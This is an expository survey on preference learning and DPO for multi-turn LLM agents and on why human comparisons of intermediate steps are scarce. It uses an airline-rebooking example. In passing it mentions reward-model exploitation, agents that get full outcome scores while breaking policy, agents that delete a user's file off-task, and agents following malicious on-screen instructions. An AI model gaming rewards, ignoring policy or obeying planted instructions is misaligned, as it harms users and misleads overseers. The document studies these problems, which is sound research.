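# Preference learning for multi-turn LLM agents and the shortage of comparisons for intermediate steps

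## Agents, trajectories and learning from comparisons

Preference learning trains a model from comparisons instead of from correct answers or numerical scores. A rater picks the better of two outputs for the same input, and training makes outputs of the preferred kind more probable. The method suits language models because people can often tell which of two replies is better even when they could not write the ideal reply and would struggle to decide whether a given reply deserves a 7 or an 8. Most work on preference learning has dealt with single replies, where each comparison consists of one prompt, two candidate answers and one label.

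An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts in an environment over several steps and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Agents search the web, edit software and handle customer requests, and a job can take dozens of steps before anyone can judge the result. Developers have plenty of comparisons between two chat replies to the same prompt, but very few between two actions an agent could have taken at the same point partway through a job.

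### The agent loop

Changing a flight is a typical job for an agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that works for an airline. The agent has software tools that read and write a booking database, a written policy it must follow, and a customer played by a second language model. In the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the policy bars changing flights on a "basic economy" ticket, but the booking system does not enforce that rule. If the agent calls the rebooking tool for such a ticket, the change goes through, so the agent has to check the ticket type first.

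Both benchmarks give the agent the policy at the outset. Suppose instead that the agent has to look up the fare rules with a tool. The job then begins like this:

1. A customer writes that she wants to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent asks for her user ID and booking reference.
2. She supplies both and confirms which Thursday flight she wants. The agent fetches the reservation, which lists the flights and the passenger but not the conditions of the fare.
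3. The agent can now rebook at once, or it can first check the fare rules.

Rebooking at once is harmless and saves a step if the ticket allows changes, but if the ticket is basic economy, it pleases the customer and breaks the airline's policy. An agent that checks the ticket type first will discover the problem, decline the change and look for another solution. In Yao and colleagues' example, the agent should refuse the change and propose cancelling and booking again. The policy permits cancellation only under certain conditions, such as when the booking is less than 24 hours old.

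The standard notation numbers the steps $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$, where $T$, the horizon, is the length of the attempt. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$: a tool call, a click or a message, together with any reasoning written for it. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as a database record or the customer's answer. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, form the next state simply by joining the three:

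$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The state is therefore the whole transcript so far, and $s_1$ holds the instructions and the customer's first message. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. "Policy" in this sense does not refer to the airline's policy. A trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$ is the full record of states and actions.

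A state in this sense includes only what the agent has seen. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for the full condition of the world, which the agent observes only in part. The difference matters at step 3, where the agent can see identical transcripts for two customers with different fares.

In the formal terms used by Zhang and colleagues, preference training on chat replies is the special case $T = 1$, where the episode ends after one prompt and one response. Agent trajectories are much longer, typically 10 to more than 100 turns according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods. In one software-engineering setup that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

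### From comparisons to a reward

The modern method of learning from comparisons predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that better fitted a short description of the task. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. The experiments with human raters needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the raters saw less than 1% of what the networks did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written formula, from about an hour of feedback.

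These clips were stretches of behaviour longer than a single step and much shorter than a whole attempt. Raters could compare them almost as fast as single states, and Christiano and colleagues found the resulting labels considerably more useful than labels for single states. The two clips in a pair generally began from different states, because the method did not assume that anyone could reset the environment to a chosen point. This made preferences harder to interpret, since one clip might look better only because it started from a better position. Training still worked in games and simulations where raters could supply hundreds or thousands of quick judgements per task.

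To learn from such choices, a training procedure needs a formula that connects the hidden quality of two options with the rater's pick. Christiano and colleagues took the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. Give each action $a$ in state $s$ a number $r(s,a)$, its reward. Write $a^w$ for the action that wins the comparison and $a^l$ for the one that loses. The model then puts the probability of that result at

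$$P(a^w \succ a^l \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a^w)}}{e^{r(s,a^w)} + e^{r(s,a^l)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a^w) - r(s,a^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two actions have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better action a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Chess Elo ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To compare clips, Christiano and colleagues replaced $r(s,a)$ with the sum of the rewards for all the steps in a clip. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

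Nobody observes $r$, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the recorded choices. For language models this is usually a copy of the model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. With $\phi$ for its parameters, fitting means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(s,a^w) - r_\phi(s,a^l)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the collected preference pairs. The loss falls as the preferred action's score rises above the rejected one's.

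The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding any amount $c(s)$ that depends on the prompt alone leaves every predicted preference unchanged (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). A reward model's scores therefore have no natural zero. They rank answers to the same prompt but do not show that any of those answers is good.

In the classical procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then trains against the fitted reward, with a penalty for drifting:

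$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\, r(s,a) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen earlier copy of the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to the answers raters compared. Without it, as Zhao notes, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

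### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning loop that keeps sampling new text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can do without either. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Setting its derivative to zero, subject to the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives

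$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a')/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward actions. The normalising term $Z(s)$ makes the tilted probabilities sum to one. Computing it is infeasible in practice because it requires summing over every text the model could write.

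Now turn the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

The awkward term depends on $s$ and not on $a$. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(s)$, and it vanishes when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ yields the DPO loss:

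$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid s)}\right).$$

The cancellation depends on the shared prompt, and it breaks down when the comparison is between two long trajectories that pass through different states.

Step 3 of the flight change can supply the numbers. Suppose a rater has preferred checking the fare rules to rebooking at once. The reference policy gives checking a probability of 0.20 and rebooking 0.60, with the rest spread over other actions. Let $\beta = 0.5$. Before training, the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. After some training the policy gives checking 0.40 and rebooking 0.30. One probability has doubled and the other has halved,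 so

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.40}{0.20} - 0.5 \log\frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.5\,(0.693 + 0.693) = 0.693,$$

and $\sigma(0.693) = 2/3$. The loss is now $-\log(2/3) \approx 0.41$. In Bradley–Terry terms, the policy's implied rewards predict that a rater would choose checking two times out of three.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is weighted by the probability that the implied rewards assign to the result opposite to the label. In the example, this weight falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/3. If the rater had mistakenly chosen the other action, the same policy would have a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and a weight of 2/3, so the mistaken label would get twice the weight of the correct one.

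### Comparing steps and comparing trajectories

The example used a step-level pair, which is two actions from the same state, here $s_3$, with a label for the better one. Both actions share the same transcript up to that point, and the DPO loss applies unchanged.

A trajectory-level pair consists of two whole attempts at the same task and a label for the better one. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) use this kind of feedback, with a rater comparing two complete conversations. They argue that the value of an action often becomes clear only from what follows. For example, a seller's very high opening price may look like a mistake but be a sensible part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. This also makes step-level labels hard to collect, because a rater who sees only the two candidate actions has to guess what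 each would lead to.

Whole-trajectory labels carry less information about any particular step. For example, one attempt might check the fare rules, find that the ticket allows changes, and then book the wrong Thursday flight. Another might rebook the same ticket without checking the rules and get the flight right. A rater will sensibly prefer the second attempt. Training on that pair alone would make rebooking without a check more probable, although the check had nothing to do with the failure.

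### Outcome rewards, process rewards and credit

Scores involve the same choice as comparisons. An outcome reward scores only the final result. In τ-bench, the reward is 1 if the final database matches the only correct one and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Agents have improved quickly by this measure. GPT-4o solved about 35% of the airline tasks in 2024, and in 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reported that leading models routinely score above 80%.

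Such a score is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it can miss misconduct along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a product return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, which their retail policy requires, and still receive a 1. The flight change has the same gap, because on a ticket that allows changes, the careful agent and the careless one leave identical databases.

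A process reward scores the intermediate steps. A process reward model (PRM) produces these scores, and a good one would rate checking above rebooking at step 3 whatever the fare turned out to be. Zhang and colleagues combine outcome and process rewards in one formula for agents, which gives a task reward on completion, a smaller reward for each step that makes measurable progress, and zero otherwise. With an outcome reward alone, every step before the last gets zero.

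Training from outcomes therefore requires working out which steps caused the result. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a limited amount of experience. The survey emphasizes how hard it is to distinguish lucky results, such as the careless rebooking of a changeable ticket, from those produced by good decisions. The simplest methods ignore this distinction and give every step in a trajectory the same credit. Zhang describes how, in a long task, a wrong tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it all receive the same penalty.

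Reinforcement learning has a standard way of stating what an ideal method would compute. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the average final reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on with its usual policy, and let $V(s)$ be the average when it also chooses the action at $s$ in its usual way. The advantage of the action is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Suppose many customers' transcripts look the same at step 3, and that agents that check at this step finish 80% of the jobs correctly, while agents that rebook at once finish 30%. If the policy chooses each action half the time, then $V(s_3) = 0.55$, so checking has an advantage of $+0.25$ and rebooking has an advantage of $-0.25$. If the rater correctly judges how each action would turn out, the label on a step-level pair records which action has the higher advantage, but not by how much.

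The figures hold only for the policy that completes the remaining steps. If the agent looked up the fare rules and then ignored them, it would do no better by checking, so the advantage of the check would fall to zero. Zhang makes the general point that a different comparison action, or a different policy for the remaining steps, defines a different quantity, even where researchers call all of them "credit".

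## Why comparisons of intermediate steps are hard to collect

Most human labels on agents' steps are absolute labels, which grade a recorded action without comparing it to an alternative. An annotator reads a finished trajectory and marks each action as right or wrong, or picks out the one that caused the task to fail. The DPO loss needs two actions from the same state, so it cannot use these labels directly. Pairing a good step from one state with a bad step from another does not meet this requirement.

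Researchers have collected thousands of absolute labels on agents' steps, but far fewer human comparisons between pairs of steps. Several of the reasons for this shortage also make absolute labels less reliable.

### The missing second action

A log of the flight change contains only one action per state. If the agent rebooked at step 3, the log doesn't contain what a check would have found. The language model can easily propose a second action from the same transcript, but to find out what that action does, a developer has to restore the environment to how it was at that step, with the same bookings, free seats and customer.

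In a simulator such as τ²-Bench, the developer can restore a saved copy of the database, but the simulated customer may answer differently the second time. At a real airline, the first rebooking has already released the Tuesday seat, and someone else may have bought it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of labelled agent steps, contrasts this with mathematics, where a solver can often go back and repair an error. An agent often cannot undo sending a wrong email or deleting an essential file.

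*EVOKE* (2026), a training method for agents, illustrates what a proper comparison requires. It records the goal and history at each step so that it can return to the same state, then runs every candidate action from that state. If one step does not reveal an action's effect, it adds a short follow-up interaction. It labels actions only after these runs, and leaves an action unlabelled if its effect is still unclear.

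Changing one action can also mean replaying the whole run. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. To get examples of rare mistakes, they inserted harmful off-task actions into normal runs. In one example, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video, as the user asked, and then deletes the video. After each insertion, they replayed the run from the beginning so that later screens would match the changed files, and checked by hand that the result still made sense.

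The number of extra steps grows quickly with the length of the job. Suppose a job takes 64 steps and a developer wants one alternative at every step, followed to the end. If each branch finishes at step 64 as well, the branch at step $t$ adds $65 - t$ new steps, and the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{64} (65 - t) = \frac{64 \times 65}{2} = 2{,}080,$$

or more than 32 times the length of the original run.

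Developers can build a comparison without running the alternative action. For web agents, *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) takes the better action from an expert's demonstration and synthesises a worse one. The result has the form of a step-level pair, but the preference label comes from how the pair was built rather than from a person comparing the two actions.

### Judging a step before its consequences

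Even when raters see two candidate actions, they have to guess what each one will lead to. Lang and colleagues argue that preferences on intermediate actions could therefore introduce "destructive biases". Their example is a chatbot that can either answer a user's question or first ask for more details. People usually want an answer, but asking may be better if the chatbot does not know enough to answer well. The rater can confirm that asking was better only by seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response.

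A bias of this kind is worse than random labelling errors. Suppose that fully informed raters would prefer the clarifying question 80% of the time, and that one label in ten is a coin flip. Raters would still choose the question in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 77\%$ of comparisons, and with enough labels the model would learn to ask. But if raters who see only the two messages choose the direct answer 70% of the time, more labels only reinforce the wrong preference. In the flight-change example, such raters would favour rebooking at once because it looks like better service than delaying to check.

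Lang and colleagues support the argument with this example but do not measure how often human raters make mistakes. Studies of failed trajectories make the premise plausible, though. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. Half of the runs contained the error that decided the outcome by step 7. By about step 12, half had reached the point after which the agent made no successful correction, but half did not show any outward sign of trouble until about step 16. Someone judging step 7 as it happened would often have had little evidence of a problem.

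Raters can also be too harsh. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed trajectories. They found 381 errors, an average of between seven and eight per trajectory, but only one in each trajectory was the critical error that caused the failure. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. A rater who penalizes every visible error will therefore mostly penalize errors that the agent later fixed.

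Showing raters what happens next, as EVOKE does, addresses Lang and colleagues' objection in principle, but it is hard to know how many steps to show. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed trajectories averaging 156 steps. The median run continued for 48 steps after the error that annotators judged to be the root cause, and 28% continued for more than 100. Evidence of the error may have appeared well before the end in many of these runs, but raters shown only the next two or three steps would probably still miss many of the errors.

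### The cost of expert attention

Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds to compare two clips of a game or a simulated robot. Records of LLM agents take much longer to judge and require trained readers. For LongRCA Bench, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science typically took 30 to 40 minutes per trajectory to identify one root-cause step and the part of the system responsible. Fan and colleagues required their annotators to have a computer science degree, a year of experience with language models and a passing score on a test.

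In *CodeTracer*, a study of coding agents, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) did the annotation themselves, with access to reference solutions and, for unclear cases, the execution environment. Zhao and colleagues had more than 63,000 steps to label and judged manual annotation alone "prohibitively expensive", so a language model drafted the labels and people checked them.

A rough calculation shows what step-level pairs might cost. If $m$ raters judge each pair at an hourly wage $w$, reading a trajectory takes $R$ hours, each trajectory supplies $n$ pairs, and each comparison takes a further $c$ hours, then

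$$\text{cost per pair} = m\,w\left(\frac{R}{n} + c\right).$$

Suppose a rater spends 35 minutes reading a trajectory, the middle of the LongRCA range, and then compares ten pairs from it at three minutes each. That comes to 6.5 minutes per pair. With two raters paid $50 an hour, each pair would cost $10.83, and a set of 100,000 would cost about $1.1 million. At the same wage, having two raters compare 100,000 pairs of clips, at four seconds per comparison, would cost about $11,000.

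Taking more pairs from each trajectory lowers the cost per pair only so far, because each pair still takes three minutes to compare. At 50 pairs per trajectory, a pair still costs about $6. Those 50 pairs also share most of their transcript, so the model probably learns less from them than from pairs from 50 different jobs. The estimate also leaves out the computing cost of running the branches and the cost of training annotators and settling disagreements. A leading AI company could afford all this once, but paying for it again with every new version of the agent is less attractive.

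Annotators also need an agreed unit to judge. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, a labelling tool for agent records, point out that studies of agent failures each build their own labelling software, and that the size of a step varies with the logging format. The way steps are displayed can also affect judgements. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) collected human votes on individual steps of agents that write research reports. GPT Researcher's reports ranked highest, but its steps received the lowest rate of upvotes, probably because it shows users terse, loosely ordered progress messages. Comparing two candidate actions from one agent, shown in the same format, would avoid this particular distortion.

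### Labels that go out of date

The advantage of an action depends on the policy that completes the job, and training changes that policy. Suppose an early version of the airline agent mostly ignores the fare rules it looks up, and completes 28% of jobs correctly after checking them and 30% after rebooking at once. A rater who sees how both branches turn out will correctly prefer rebooking. Later, training teaches the agent to obey the rules it has read, and 80% of jobs succeed after a check, so the rater's old label is now wrong.

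Other labels stay true but become less useful. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns the preference, and once that weight has fallen from 1/2 to 1/100, the pair has almost no further effect. As the agent improves, it also gets further into its jobs, reaches states nobody has labelled, and makes new mistakes there. *EVOKE* accounts for this by taking its states from the policy's own runs, including detours and failing stretches. It also gives priority to actions the policy favours when filling each set of worse actions.

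In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) avoided much of the problem in mathematics by collecting labels on solutions from a single model that they kept fixed. They retrained their reward model several times during collection and used it to select wrong solutions that it rated highly, because they considered these the most useful for annotators to label. In a smaller experiment that used a large reward model in place of the annotators, they estimated that labelling randomly chosen solutions required about 2.6 times as much data as this kind of selection.

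Labels of clear mistakes should stay valid longer than preferences between two defensible actions. Misreading a date or breaking the airline's rules is wrong whichever policy continues from that step, but a preference between defensible actions depends on a forecast of how the agent will continue.

### Steps that are neither right nor wrong

Agents often have to gather information before they can act. Suppose the airline agent searches for Thursday flights and then looks up the fare rules, which turn out to bar any change. The search contributed nothing, but it was reasonable. Fan and colleagues note that whether such a step was useful often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent relies on what it found or never needs it. *PRO-Step* (2026) points to a similar difficulty among AI labellers, who agreed almost perfectly on answers but at close to chance on intermediate reasoning.

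Annotation schemes for absolute labels can accommodate these steps. AgentProcessBench has a neutral label, which also covers steps that fail through bad luck, such as opening a valid web address that doesn't load. Ning and colleagues count an inefficient or exploratory action as acceptable as long as it is a genuine attempt at the user's task.

A rater who has to choose between two equally sensible searches, with no option to mark a tie, will pick one more or less arbitrarily, and the training loss treats the pick as a real preference. Absolute labels do not solve this, because labeling two steps "correct" doesn't show which is better.

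Researchers can instead let raters express doubt, but then they have to discard some of the data. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) asked people whether an agent should answer directly or call a tool for updated information. This is a step-level comparison, similar to the choice between rebooking and checking. Raters could give a firm preference or say that they were unsure but leaned one way. Of 5,592 cases, only 3,016 had average ratings clear enough to keep. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

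### How far annotators agree

AgentProcessBench has human labels for every step of its trajectories. Fan and colleagues chose 200 tasks, from questions that require several lookups to the customer service jobs of τ²-Bench, and had five models attempt each one. This gave them 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Annotators gave each step an absolute label:

- **+1** if the step is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes noticing and correcting an earlier mistake.
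- **0** if it is reasonable but has little or no effect on progress.
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misreads a tool's output, makes up evidence or breaks a policy.

Under an error-propagation rule, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. If the airline agent rebooks a basic economy ticket and then charges the customer for the difference in fare, both steps get −1. If it then correctly answers a separate question about baggage, that step gets +1. The rule makes labels more consistent, but one judgement about where an error began can determine a whole series of labels.

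Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since both give one label much more often than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, which implies a $p_e$ of about 0.53. The annotators thus covered roughly three quarters of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

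Pilot studies had shown that people were inconsistent on the more complex tasks, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions, along with labels written by three language models. The final labels matched those of the individual models on only 67% to 72% of steps, which suggests that the annotators did not simply copy them. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps.

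Fan and colleagues conclude that the aids mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. That may be right, but the 84.06% measures how often unaided work matched labels that aided experts had already agreed on, not how often two unaided people agree. Two people who each matched those labels on 84% of steps could still disagree with each other on as many as 32%.

Studies that put other questions to annotators have had very different results:

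| Study | Judgement | Average length | Help and exclusions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Label every step +1, 0 or −1 | 8.5 steps | Official solutions, model-written labels | 89.1%, κ = 0.767 |
| Ning and colleagues | Is this action off-task, and in what way? | About 4 labelled steps | Uninformative steps removed | κ = 0.84 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Which step caused the failure? | 29.3 steps | Model drafts, details of the failure | κ = 0.91 |
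| Qi and colleagues, code | Which step caused the failure? | 119.7 steps | As above, with 24 of 110 trajectories dropped | κ = 0.674 |
| LongRCA Bench | Which step caused the failure? | 156.3 steps | Model-written summaries without suggested causes | 40.3% exact |

Much of the spread in annotator agreement comes from the question annotators were asked. Ning and colleagues had three annotators judge 2,264 actions, and the definition of "off-task" made many of the decisions easy. Inefficient, exploratory and unsuccessful actions all counted as on-task. More than half of the off-task actions followed malicious instructions planted on the screen, and some of the rest were detours the researchers had inserted. People can evidently recognise when an agent deletes the user's video for no reason, but this doesn't show that they can choose the better of two genuine attempts at a task.

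Length also seems to reduce agreement. Qi and colleagues used the same question and procedure for both sets, and kappa was 0.91 for customer service but 0.674 for the much longer coding runs. Code is also harder to read, so length may not explain the whole difference.

The coding figure would have been even lower without exclusions. Qi and colleagues dropped the 24 trajectories on which all three annotators chose different steps. On the remaining 86, pairs of annotators picked the same step 66.7% of the time. Including the dropped trajectories, on which no pair agreed, lowers agreement to $0.667 \times 86/110$, or about 52%.

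In LongRCA Bench, two annotators blamed the same step in 40.3% of 310 pairs of annotations, which were made before experts settled the disagreements. Two random picks from a record of 156 steps would match less than 1% of the time, so the annotators were clearly not choosing at random. But when they disagreed, their choices were usually far apart. Only half of all pairs, including the exact matches, were within five steps of each other, and 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. Many annotators disagreed about which part of the system was to blame, such as the component that planned the work or the one that carried it out. When they agreed on the component, they chose the same step 59% of the time, and otherwise they almost never did.

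Reported agreement is higher where annotators could see reference solutions or worked from a shared draft. Li and colleagues had the reference solutions and reached a kappa of 0.73 on which decision set off a failure, measured on the 15% of trajectories that two of them labelled. Zhao and colleagues report between 0.78 and 0.94 for their main labels, but both of their annotators reviewed the same model-written draft, which could have drawn them towards the same answer.

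The low end of the range comes from the pilot study by Qi and colleagues, in which annotators were not looking for a single step to blame. Kappa was 0.538 when they judged whether a step contained an error, even though they had to cite evidence for each error. It fell to 0.378 when they judged whether the agent later repaired the error, kept relying on it or never used it again. A rater has to trace consequences in the same way to judge how good a step is.

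All these figures are for absolute labels. Comparing two candidate actions may well be easier than finding the source of a failure in 150 steps, since the rater knows which step to judge. The high agreement between raters in *Temporally Blind* gives some support for this, although they faced the same simple choice in every case.

### The head start in mathematics

Human step labels are far more plentiful for mathematical reasoning. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems and is more than 90 times the size of AgentProcessBench. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were either subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful.

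Most of the obstacles to collecting comparisons for agents are weaker in math. The state of a solution is the text so far, so comparing next steps does not require restoring an environment or asking a customer again. Whether a line of algebra follows from the previous one does not depend on who writes the next line. A program can also check the answers to most problems, which let Lightman and colleagues identify wrong solutions automatically before anyone read them.

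Labeling steps only up to the first incorrect one keeps the work manageable, but it works poorly for agents, which make many errors, repair most of them and carry on. Labeling would often end at an error that did not matter and leave the later steps unlabeled.

Even PRM800K consists of absolute labels rather than comparisons. In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, annotators labelled several alternatives for the same step. These labels come closest to step-level comparisons, since a positive and a negative alternative for the same step can directly form a pair.

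### A collection of human step-level pairs

Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did collect true pairs on a large scale in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*. Their agents are characters in a simulated town who must organize a social event, such as a coffee tasting, though each knows only part of the plan. A human annotator controls two or three of the characters. Whenever one of these characters faces a decision, GPT-4o proposes three options, and the annotator picks one or writes a better one.

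Eight software engineers worked through 30 such events in four weeks and produced 57,239 pairs. Each decision yields more than one pair, because the accepted option is paired with every rejected one. The published counts imply about 28,000 decisions. If the engineers all worked 40 hours a week, they spent an average of just under three minutes on each.

The set-up supplies the missing second action without rewinding the simulation, because all three options exist before any of them takes effect. But Lang and colleagues' objection still applies, because only the accepted option runs. The annotators judged whether an option was feasible, fitted what the character knew and served the character's goal, without seeing what the rejected options would have led to.

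Nearly 40% of the pairs are about how important a character should consider a memory, rather than about actions. Actions and lines of dialogue together make up just over half.

Gao and colleagues used the data to train three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to imitate the accepted outputs, without using comparisons, and then applied DPO to the pairs. Two AI judges scored the characters' behaviour in ten new events from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as being in the right place and acting at the right time. Averaged over models and criteria, imitation raised the scores by about 0.61 points, and DPO added another 0.06. DPO raised the score for being in the right place the most, by 0.21 points, while the timing score fell very slightly.

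Some of the gain from imitation may come from copying a stronger model rather than from the annotators' choices. GPT-4o, which is stronger than the models being trained, wrote nearly all the accepted outputs. Imitation raised the smallest model's average score from 1.82 to 2.67, almost level with GPT-4o's 2.70. Gao and colleagues did not train a model on randomly chosen GPT-4o outputs, so their results cannot separate the two effects. The DPO stage is a cleaner test of the comparisons, though imitation had already taught the models what the preferred outputs looked like.

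During collection, GPT-4o also ranked its own three options. Its top choice matched the human choice for 39.6% of actions and 31.2% of plans, compared with about 33% for random picking. This could mean that the engineers noticed things that GPT-4o missed, or that another engineer would have chosen differently. Because only one person judged each decision, the data don't show which explanation is correct.

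## Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories

Developers can do without step-level pairs by comparing complete attempts at the same task. The agent starts both attempts from the beginning, so developers don't have to restore an environment partway through, and they can often use a final score instead of a human rater to choose the better attempt. The hard part is then the training loss, which has to turn one label on two long trajectories into changes at dozens of separate decisions.

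### Pairing failures with expert attempts

The simplest approach treats a whole trajectory as one long reply. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, took it with exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), a method that works in rounds:

1. A model learns to imitate expert trajectories. This stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and uses no comparisons.
2. The model attempts each training task once. If its final score differs from the expert's, the better attempt becomes the winner of a pair and the worse one the loser.
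3. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model goes on to collect fresh failures.

The probability of the agent's side of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The DPO loss therefore adds up a log ratio for every step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ETO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right),$$

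where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the winning and losing attempts.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, in three simulated environments: an online shop (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). Expert trajectories averaged between 5 and 14 turns. On ScienceWorld tasks unlike those in training, the average score rose from 53.0 out of 100 after imitation to 65.0 after ETO. Adding the agent's own successes to the imitation data raised it only to 54.3, so the model learned something from the failures that it did not learn from more successes. On ALFWorld, ETO raised the score from 60.0 to 68.6 on familiar kinds of tasks and from 67.2 to 72.4 on new ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the final score, lowered the ALFWorld scores to 22.1 and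 29.1, which Song and colleagues attribute to PPO's instability.

### A separate normalising term for every state

ETO treats a whole trajectory as a single choice, which lets the normalising term cancel as it does in DPO. This term sums over all possible trajectories for a task, so it depends only on the task and is the same for both attempts. But an agent chooses only its actions, one at a time, and the rest of the trajectory comes from the customer or the database.

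Shi and colleagues object that a step-by-step treatment has a separate term $Z(s_t)$ for each state. If one substitutes DPO's expression for the reward at every step, the difference between the two attempts' total rewards contains the leftover

$$\beta \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log Z(s_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log Z(s_t^l) \right).$$

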